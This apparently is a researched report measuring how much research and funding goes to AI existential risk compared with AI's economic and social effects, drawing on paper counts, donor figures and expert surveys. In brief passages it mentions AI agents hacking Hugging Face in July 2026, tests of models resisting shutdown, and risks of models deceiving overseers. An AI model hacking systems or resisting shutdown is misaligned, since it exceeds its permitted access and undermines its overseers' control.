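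System misspecification was still the most common category in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's larger collection of 1,780 safety papers, which included work from organisations that worry most about catastrophe, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk and CSER. This category covers poor modelling choices, models that fit their training data too closely, and flawed benchmarks. Words about catastrophic risk were far more common in these papers than in the ethics papers, and the categories also included AI systems that improve themselves, AI-assisted coups and the design of biological weapons. One of the two researchers sorted the papers from titles and abstracts alone, and may have missed concerns that appear only in the full text.

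### A rough estimate

Combining the first two counts gives a rough share for research that names existential or global catastrophic risk. ETO's 45,000 safety articles over six years average 7,500 a year, and Jehn and colleagues found about 150 documents in 2023:

150 / 7,500 = 0.02, or 2% of safety research

2% × 2% = 0.04% of AI research

About one document names these risks for every 2,500 articles on AI, and that count includes documents that aren't about AI. Counting only the roughly 38 documents in the AI group lowers the figures to 0.5% of safety research and 0.01% of AI research.

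The calculation also compares a 2023 count with a six-year average. If safety research grew steadily by 312% from 2018 to 2023, ETO's total implies about 13,600 safety articles in 2023 alone. The 150 documents would then equal 1.1% of safety research, and the 38 about 0.3%. ETO's newer data make less difference, since they imply about 307,000 AI articles a year, of which 150 is 0.05%.

These are ratios rather than shares, because the two databases differ. Jehn and colleagues searched the full text of documents where OpenAlex had it, while ETO classified English-language articles using their titles and abstracts. Many of the 150 documents are philosophy or policy papers that ETO would not class as safety research, and some may not be in its database.

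The biggest problem with the 0.04% estimate is that it omits relevant work that uses neither term, such as a test of whether a model resists shutdown. The estimate is a reasonable guide to how often researchers name these risks, but it almost certainly understates how much research could help prevent an existential catastrophe from AI.

### Should interpretability and alignment training count?

The extent to which existential risk research is undercounted depends largely on interpretability and alignment training, which account for 1,114 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences.

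There is a good case for counting interpretability and alignment training as existential-risk research. People who fear that a capable AI system might deceive its overseers want to inspect its reasoning, and interpretability may eventually let them. Alignment training addresses how to give a system the goals its makers intend, which is the central problem in many extinction scenarios. A count that left out both subjects would omit much of the work done by people worried about AI takeover.

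Researchers have many reasons besides existential risk to study how AI models work and how to train them to behave well. A company may want to know why its model makes mistakes, or to make a chatbot more polite and useful. A model's inner workings are also interesting in their own right, and a paper on them can advance an academic career whether or not it reduces any risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose any sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms, but measuring the balance requires one somewhere. Several are possible:

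| What counts | Papers | Share of safety papers | Share of all 55,794 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every safety subject | 2,328 | 100% | 4.2% |
| All except interpretability | 1,671 | 72% | 3.0% |
| All except alignment training | 1,871 | 80% | 3.4% |
| All except both | 1,214 | 52% | 2.2% |
| Dangerous capabilities, scheming, control, model organisms, biological risk, scalable oversight, monitoring and agent foundations | 350 | 15% | 0.6% |
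| Dangerous capabilities, scheming, control, model organisms and biological risk only | 106 | 5% | 0.2% |

Leaving out both subjects cuts the total roughly in half. If they made up the same proportion of safety papers in 2026 as in the whole period, that year's figure would fall from 8.3% to about 4.3%. Whether to include them matters even more when comparing the total with the number of documents that name the risk. On the same assumption, about 360 papers at the three conferences in 2025 were on the two subjects, more than nine times the roughly 38 documents a year in the AI group found by Jehn and colleagues.

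No row of the table exactly measures research on existential risk, because each includes or excludes whole subjects. An interpretability paper, for example, may or may not belong, depending on the harm its authors want to prevent. The LessWrong post scores each safety paper on how central safety is to it, but not on its relevance to existential risk. The researchers behind the post thought a score for existential risk would be valuable, but found that language models were poor at the task and that even people sometimes gave contradictory answers.

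*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, by a writer using the name Corm, describes a database that now holds close to 4,000 papers. Corm started with about 350 safety papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models pick out and summarise those that were clearly about safety. Corm's impression is that academics wrote most of the papers in the database to build reputations rather than to lower the odds of a catastrophe.

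This is one person's opinion of other people's motives, and a paper written to advance a career can still be useful. But if most of the safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were written for similar reasons, then papers meant to reduce existential risk made up less than 2.1% of all papers accepted there from 2019 to 2026.

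## How much research addresses AI's economic and social effects?

No single count covers all research on AI's wider effects. This work is even harder to count than research on existential risk because its researchers work in many disciplines and publish in different places. A computer scientist who measures bias in a hiring model usually presents the results at a conference. An economist who studies AI and wages circulates a working paper, which may take years to reach a journal. Lawyers write about copyright in law reviews, sociologists write books about surveillance, and doctors and education researchers test AI in hospitals and classrooms.

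Even the broad counts differ greatly. Using keywords suggested by experts, *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) found 36,022 papers from 2010 to 2022 on "responsible AI", meaning AI's ethical, social and legal side. It found only 851 papers at the leading responsible-AI conferences from 2018 to 2022, so a count limited to those conferences would miss most of the literature.

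In *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) identified 1,291 studies published from 2010 onwards, 768 of them about well-being. To find studies of AI's effects, they searched Scopus for a word such as "impact" within three words of both a term for AI and a word such as "health" or "employment". That search could easily miss a paper called "Gender bias in résumé screening", even though the paper would concern one of AI's best-known social harms.

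### Responsible AI at six conferences

Six AI conferences accepted 1,521 papers on responsible AI in 2025, up from 1,278 in 2024 and 329 in 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*. Four of the conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI) are general, and the other two (AIES and FAccT) specialise in ethics and fairness. Stanford HAI found the papers by keyword.

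These totals overstate research on wider effects because they include security and safety, the largest subject, with 641 papers in 2025. Fairness and bias had 462, transparency and explainability 405, and privacy and data governance 248. The four counts add up to more than the total of 1,521 because some papers count under several subjects. At least 880 papers (1,521 − 641) were about the other three subjects and not safety, and at most 1,115 (462 + 405 + 248) covered any of the three. Fairness and privacy alone account for between 462 and 710.

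Responsible AI made up about 8% of papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, a share that has stayed roughly flat since 2019. In the LessWrong count, the share of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 0.3% to 6.1% over the same years. Subtracting 6.1% from 8% does not reliably give the share for fairness and privacy, because one count used keywords and the other a language model, and they did not necessarily pick out the same safety papers.

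None of the four subjects covers wages, employment or competition between companies. Roytburg and Miller found nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences, but their count also leaves out most economics research.

### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looks at what happens to AI after its release. The researchers collected 9,439 papers, dated January 2020 to March 2025, on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, the researchers classed 1,178 papers, or 12%, as research on safety and reliability, a category that includes ethics and bias.

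They then divided each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. That left 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers. A keyword search for areas where AI in everyday use could do serious harm matched only 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers:

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
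|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 |
| Commerce, including advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them. Only four papers in the whole collection examined moderation and filtering, which companies use every day to block harmful requests and answers.

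The percentages are rough. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients. But only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. The rest presumably included papers about using AI for medical or financial work rather than about its harms.

Still, the table fits the pattern that Strauss and colleagues found. Companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, and left research on bias largely to universities. Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap, because the companies hold the records of conversations and failures. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that publishes evidence of harm risks lawsuits and lost customers. That is plausible, but their data cover only published work, and companies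 may study these problems privately.

### What economists study

Economists study how AI affects productivity, jobs, wages, growth and market power. Many treat a job as a bundle of tasks. When an accounting firm gives some tasks to AI, it needs fewer hours from its accountants. But if accounting becomes cheaper, clients may buy more of it, which raises demand for the tasks that accountants still do. New tasks may also appear, such as checking the AI's work. Whether wages and employment rise or fall depends on the relative size of these effects.

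Economists try to identify the jobs most likely to change by estimating how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform or help with, a measure they call exposure. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns against reading exposure as a forecast of job losses, because employers may not adopt the technology or may use it to help workers.

Evidence from labour markets is mixed. Ruan cites a European study that linked exposure to AI with employment growth, mainly in skilled occupations, and an American one that found lower employment where companies adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers took up chatbots quickly, but that their earnings and hours changed little in the first years. Stanford HAI reports more recent American figures, in which employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from 2024 while the number of older developers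 kept growing. AI may be the cause, but a general slowdown in hiring would also hit young developers first.

Productivity is easier to study, because researchers can compare people who have an AI tool with similar people who don't. Stanford HAI reports gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, and weaker or negative effects in work that requires more judgement. These studies cover particular tasks over fairly short periods, so they don't show how many people companies will eventually employ.

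Ruan cites research on market power linking investment in AI to higher sales and more new products, with the growth concentrated among larger companies. Other economists study how AI affects the distribution of income. If machines replace workers, a larger share of income goes to the people who own the machines, which can widen the gap in wealth.

Economists disagree most about growth. A simple estimate multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving. If AI cut costs by 20% in tasks that make up 10% of the economy, productivity would see a one-time gain of about 2% (0.20 × 0.10). If AI could also do scientific research, it might speed up invention and so raise the growth rate, unless tasks that only people can do slowed progress. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found projections ranging from negligible to potentially unbounded growth, mainly because economists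 make different assumptions about how capable AI will become and how much of the economy it will transform.

### Today's AI, transformative AI and extinction

Many economists use the term "transformative AI" for systems that could do most work or change the economy on a similar scale. The works Ruan cites give a rough idea of how much attention it gets, though they are not a representative sample because Ruan chose them for their bearing on a theory of economic value. Ruan cites 24 works on jobs, most of them about past automation or AI of the kind already in use. Ruan also cites ten works on growth, seven of which deal with transformative technology. Only two of the ten weigh growth against possible harm, and only one of these, a 2024 model by Jones, is about existential risk.

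Searches by Luna Carmeno and colleagues give a rough count of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation whose papers are widely read by economists. They looked for a term for AI in the title, together with a word such as "effect" and a word such as "health", "employment" or "inequality". The search retrieved 646 papers from 2010 to 2024, before any check for relevance. A parallel search with words about the environment retrieved 652. Since few economists specialise in AI's environmental effects, the two searches probably retrieved many of the same papers, partly because they included common words such as "resources". They would also have missed papers with only "automation" or "robots" in the title, and NBER is one of several places where economists post working papers.

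*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that extinction comes up so rarely because it fits economists' habits badly. Economists like to study trade-offs, in which people give up some of one thing to get more of another, and a paper about the extreme case of losing everything may be hard to publish. The guide offers no figures on rejected papers, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

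Research agendas for transformative AI exist, including one that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal published in 2025. A newer guide collects open questions from that agenda, the UK AI Security Institute and other sources. One question builds on Carroll's 2015 proof that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker can do does best by paying the worker a fixed share of what the work brings in. The proof assumes that nothing the worker does can severely harm the employer, which may be false if the worker is a powerful AI system. The open question is what arrangement would then best balance the system's usefulness against the chance of catastrophe.

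Other questions in the guide look like ordinary economics. If AI replaced most workers, nearly all income could go to the owners of capital. An economist might study that as a problem of inequality, but the guide also treats it as a way for a small elite to gain power and keep it permanently. A count based on titles and abstracts would probably classify such a study under wider effects, even if its author worried about a permanent dictatorship.

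### Many papers, few tests of cause and effect

Research on AI in education shows that a field can publish a great deal without learning much about AI's effects. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers from a collection on AI in primary and secondary schools. Only 52 of them, or 3%, could test cause and effect. In October 2025 the collection held more than 800 papers, and AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* found 20 high-quality causal studies among them, or about 2.5%. The collection had roughly doubled by the end of June 2026, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues. If the reviewers applied the same standard both times, the share of strong studies barely rose.

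If a survey finds that pupils who use chatbots get lower marks, chatbots may harm learning, or struggling pupils may be more likely to use them. To tell which, researchers need a comparable group without the chatbot, ideally assigned at random. Such studies have found that pupils generally learn more when AI explains things or sets practice questions than when it does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* reports that 54% of American middle and high school students said in a 2025 survey that they used AI for school, but it describes the causal evidence as especially thin for American schools.

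Medicine has a similar problem, despite the huge number of articles that ETO counted. Stanford HAI cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI. Nearly half of the studies tested the AI on exam-style questions, where a high score does not show that the system helps patients, and only 5% used real clinical data.

Of the studies of human well-being that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed, 54% were conceptual, meaning they relied on argument, theory or earlier literature. Another 28% were quantitative and 18% qualitative. Among the eight subjects, existential risk had the highest share of conceptual studies, at 86%, which is understandable because nobody has observed such an event. The shares for health (66%) and social cohesion (64%) are more surprising, since researchers could observe many of AI's effects in these areas today.

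Quantitative research can also give an unbalanced picture. Of the environmental studies in the same review, 62% were quantitative and 82% presented AI's effects as positive. Many tested tools designed to save energy or cut pollution. Of the few that considered indirect effects, such as people using more of something once AI makes it cheaper, only 53% were positive.

### Which effects get the most and least study?

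Lists of AI risks offer some evidence of which dangers experts recognise. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues maintain a database, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), whose March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 published lists and frameworks. Such frameworks have multiplied quickly. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 of them, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Slattery and colleagues sort the risks into 24 types, from unfair discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals against people's wishes.

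Socioeconomic or environmental harms appear in more than 75% of the frameworks, as do failures of AI systems themselves. The second group is much broader than loss of control, because it also includes unreliable models and models whose decisions nobody can explain. Far fewer frameworks cover dangers from AI systems interacting with one another (7%) or the welfare of AI systems (3%). The average framework covers only eight of the 24 types of risk.

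Listing a risk takes much less work than studying it, so these figures are weak evidence of how much research each risk receives. For example, 62% of the risks in the database arise after an AI system's release and only 13% before, while Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrates on the stage before release. This mismatch may be smaller than it looks, since testing a model before release can prevent harm afterwards.

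Some of AI's wider effects get a great deal of study. Computer scientists publish hundreds of papers a year on bias and fairness at the main conferences, and economists have studied jobs and productivity extensively. In the review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues, the most common subjects in the research on well-being were employment, inequality and social cohesion, a category that includes misinformation, surveillance and concentration of power. Health and income came next. Energy use and carbon emissions made up 72% of the environmental research, and fewer than 5% of those studies considered water.

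Few studies in the review examined how AI affects people's happiness or their ability to think and remember. The search terms included "happiness" and "well-being", so research on happiness probably is scarce. The small number of studies on thinking and memory may be partly due to the search method. The terms did not include "memory", "cognition" or "learning", and the main search ended in December 2024, before much of the recent research on chatbots in schools was published.

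Only 1% of the well-being studies dealt with the people who make AI possible, such as the low-paid workers who label training data, or with communities near mines and data centres. Luna Carmeno and colleagues also found little research on whether AI makes jobs more or less satisfying. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* points to further gaps in economics research on whether market concentration in AI gives companies political power and on how AI affects poor countries. These countries could lose a common route out of poverty if machines replace the cheap labour they now offer.

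## Who does each kind of research, and who pays for it?

The best-known estimate is that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people worked on AI safety in 2025. Nobody appears to have made a comparable estimate for research on AI's wider effects. Funding is also hard to compare, because a few large donors provide most philanthropic funding for AI safety, while research on wider effects relies on university salaries and many scattered grants.

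### How many people work on AI safety?

McAleese (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other safety work, such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

McAleese listed every AI safety organisation that a web search and an AI research tool turned up, then estimated how many people at each worked on safety. McAleese based the estimates on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and describes each one as an intuitive guess. The technical list has 67 active organisations. The largest are the UK AI Security Institute, with an estimated 50 people, and Anthropic, with 40.

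This method misses people who study AI safety without belonging to an AI safety organisation, including many university researchers. Readers also pointed out missing Chinese groups and low figures for listed organisations. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true technical count might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people instead of 600. Some of the apparent growth since 2022 may also come from finding organisations that the first count overlooked.

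However, the total probably includes some people who don't research existential risk. It includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study AI's present effects on society, and 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator. Of the 489 people in the published table of non-technical organisations, only 161 are at organisations that McAleese labels as doing research. Most of the others work in governance or advocacy.

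The count stops in September 2025, and the field has grown since. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity, and the training organisation BlueDot Impact grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months. A rough estimate from April 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year, though not all will stay in the field.

A similar list for research on AI's wider effects would be much harder to make. An economist may spend a third of the year on AI and wages and the rest on minimum-wage laws, and staff pages don't show the split. The total could easily exceed 1,100, given how many papers on fairness and bias appear each year, but many of the people who write them presumably work on other subjects too.

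### Donors who worry about catastrophe

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that this organisation alone committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and efforts to expand the field. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

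Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main donors as of 1 November 2026. Manifund, itself a small funder, gives a higher 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving because it adds up all the published grants from two of Coefficient's funds.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
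| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. These totals are rough because many of the figures are guesses from public information, and they count money twice when it passes from one funder to another. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its causes, including animal welfare. The funders are also less independent than they look when listed in separate rows. In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $63 million in grants, of which Moskovitz is paying $29 million and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn $34 million.

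Only part of this money goes to research. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, but donors also pay for training courses, career changes and policy campaigns.

### Money for research on jobs, rights and democracy

Funding for research on AI's wider effects comes from more places, and nobody seems to have calculated the total. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon announced a joint programme on fairness in AI worth up to $20 million. UK Research and Innovation, the British public research funder, put £31 million into a responsible-AI programme in 2023. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years on areas such as democracy, education and work.

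Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year is less than a fifth of what the donors in the table gave in 2025. But that comparison can't show which side has more money, because it leaves out the salaries universities pay to economists, lawyers and sociologists who study AI as part of their ordinary jobs.

Some donors pay for both kinds of research. Coefficient Giving expects to give $10 million to $30 million through a 2026 call for work on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call is not for building new AI tools (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). Coefficient Giving's $68 million renewal for Epoch AI also supports new work on the economics of AI.

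The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced $250 million in May 2026 for "economic futures", or ways to spread the gains from AI. Manifund estimates the foundation's AI safety giving at $250 million too, but bases that figure on a different programme, "AI resilience". That programme covers biological and cyber threats and the safety of AI models, but also AI's impact on young people, so part of it concerns AI's wider effects on society.

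Governments fund both kinds of research too. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million with money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic donors. An earlier £8.5 million programme, announced in 2024, paid for research on protecting society from AI harms such as deepfakes. In the United States, the NSF and the defence research agency DARPA run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control.

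### How much could the AI companies' listings add?

The largest sums are still projections. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give away $37 billion a year. In the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rounded this to about $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends in a year.

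Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

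None of this money is available yet. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the founders can withdraw their pledges and that the amounts depend on Anthropic's share price. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts 10% a year as a reasonable guess, but warns that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests.

The projections also cover every cause the donors might support, including global health and animal welfare. Even so, if AI safety received 5% of $37 billion, it would get as much as all the funders in the table expected to give in 2026. The same 5% spent on wider effects would be almost 19 times what Humanity AI plans to give per year on average. The preferences of a fairly small number of newly rich people could therefore shift the balance a long way in either direction.

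### How money and careers steer research

Donors influence research most directly by announcing what they will pay for. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, which would exclude an institute on AI and wages, for example. Open Philanthropy's earlier *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) emphasised the risk that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them.

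Some of the imbalance among these donors is deliberate. When Smith asked why Coefficient Giving did not spend more on American democracy, Berger replied that the problem was less neglected than others. A donor who reasons this way will give less to research on AI's wider effects if other foundations already fund it, even if the donor considers those effects important. That makes sense for one donor, but it makes a large donor's grants a poor guide to how serious it thinks each problem is.

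Researchers who depend on a few donors can lose their funding when those donors change course. The Long-Term Future Fund, an early supporter of individual AI safety researchers, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in 2026. But donors can pay for work that neither companies nor governments have done. When OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, and Berger told Smith that Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

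The planned listings create a conflict of interest. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Researchers whose salaries come from Anthropic shares might hesitate to recommend rules that would lower the share price. As a precaution, Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI companies, but by default it donates its stakes to a malaria charity so that it won't profit from the policies it supports.

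Companies and nonprofits compete for the same researchers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that staff at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, have tripled or quadrupled their pay by moving to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies can also offer access to unreleased models and to usage records that outside researchers lack. But they have a say in what their employees study and publish. Strauss and colleagues found that company research leaned towards training and testing models before release.

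University careers tend to steer researchers toward AI's wider effects on society. An economist without a permanent post needs papers in journals that other economists respect, and the guide for economists discussed earlier suggests that a paper on extinction may be hard to place. A paper on wages fits existing methods and has reviewers who know the subject. An AI safety fellowship, by contrast, gives a young researcher pay, a supervisor and colleagues who already take existential risk seriously. Both routes probably reinforce the division, because people learn to ask the questions that their likely employers value.

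### Do a few donors drive the field?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the technology industry, argues that a few donors in the effective altruism movement provide much of the funding for hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Fortune (2025) reported Weiss-Blatt's estimate that Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried had together spent over $1 billion on research and other efforts to reduce existential risk from AI. In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt put the total at nearly $3 billion. If both totals count the same things, the grants planned for 2026 could account for most of the difference.

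Manifund's figures support the claim for philanthropy, since one couple supplied most of the 2025 money. Papers at the main machine-learning conferences fit it much less well. The researchers behind the LessWrong count of those papers also searched the author affiliations and acknowledgements in the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such a link in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 from 2026, or 16%.

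The list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the 150 papers may have had no philanthropic money. Over the whole period from 2019, 120 of about 2,300 safety papers (5%) credited Open Philanthropy, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute.

The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, and it could not detect organisations outside the list or grants that authors did not acknowledge. But even if twice as many papers from 2026 had links to a listed organisation or funder as the search found, more than two-thirds would have none. Most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside the circle that Weiss-Blatt describes.

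Donors may still have influenced many of those researchers indirectly. Coefficient Giving says in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it "jumpstarted" the field from 2015, mainly by paying for training and early research centres. A professor who took up alignment after supervising a student from one of those programmes would not appear in the 150. The published figures also don't show which subjects the linked papers address, so donors could have supported most of the few papers on scheming or control but only a small share of the hundreds on interpretability. Counting conference papers also leaves out policy reports and forum posts, and organisations that rely on donors may write a larger share of those.

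## Which AI risks do experts think matter most?

Papers and grants show what people study, which may differ from what experts think deserves study. Surveys of experts seem to contradict each other, largely because their questions differ. In 2024, only 3.4% of AI researchers in one survey named existential risk as their main worry about AI. In another large survey, in 2023, 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

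### What worries AI researchers most?

A team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv since 2020. The survey ran in June and July 2024 and produced 4,260 usable responses from 92 countries. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", came with an empty box instead of a list, and 3,718 people filled it in. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted the answers into 51 categories, including these:

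| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came 16th, with about 126 people (3.4%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology and worry about how people will use it. They present the 3.4% figure as a corrective to AI safety's attention to long-term, speculative risks.

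Respondents' main worries varied with their views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most things. About half thought AGI was inevitable, and 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it was inevitable. The second group was five times as likely to worry most about hype.

### How the categories change the ranking

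The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment are separate categories, though each can involve people losing control of very capable systems. Adding them to existential risk gives

3.4% + 4.0% + 2.0% + 1.0% = 10.4%

which almost equals malicious use, the largest category.

The true combined share is probably a little lower than 10.4%, because one answer could go into as many as three categories. An answer expressing fear that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, for example, might be counted three times. In the UCL results, malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. With a similar overlap, the combined share here would be about 9.7%.

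Some of these answers may have little to do with extinction. One person in the alignment category worried about people using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it served their interests, a concern that could apply to a bank approving loans. Another, in the advanced AI category, only called AGI "the most interesting one". The malicious use category, however, could include extinction risks, such as terrorists using AI to design a pandemic. Karanam, the main coder of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who mentioned misuse specified what they had in mind.

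Merging categories also raises the totals for other worries, to as much as 20.5% for malicious use and misuse. Jobs, inequality, concentration of power, the profit motive and the conduct of technology companies together make up as much as 20.1%. The survey therefore puts existential risk and closely related fears at 3.4% to 10.4%, and under any reasonable grouping most researchers had a different main worry.

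Offering a list also changes the answers, because people readily tick harms they would not have thought of first. When the same researchers picked harms from a list, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Only 1.1% wrote about training data and 4.0% about privacy when they answered in their own words.

### A panel that rated 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked for much more detailed judgements. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked mainly on AI risk and governance. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

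The experts considered 24 risks, the same types that Slattery and colleagues use in their database. For each risk they knew about, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. An expert might put 10 points on negligible harm, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. Scoring the levels from 1 to 5 gives that expert's average severity:

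(10 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 25 × 4 + 15 × 5) / 100 = 3.15

The experts did this twice. In one scenario, governments and organisations continued as they were. In the other, they took pragmatic, cost-effective steps against AI risks. These five risks had the highest average severity in the first scenario:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | Chance with pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|---|
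| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons, break into computers or spread copies of themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could therefore count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons", so the percentages can't be added up.

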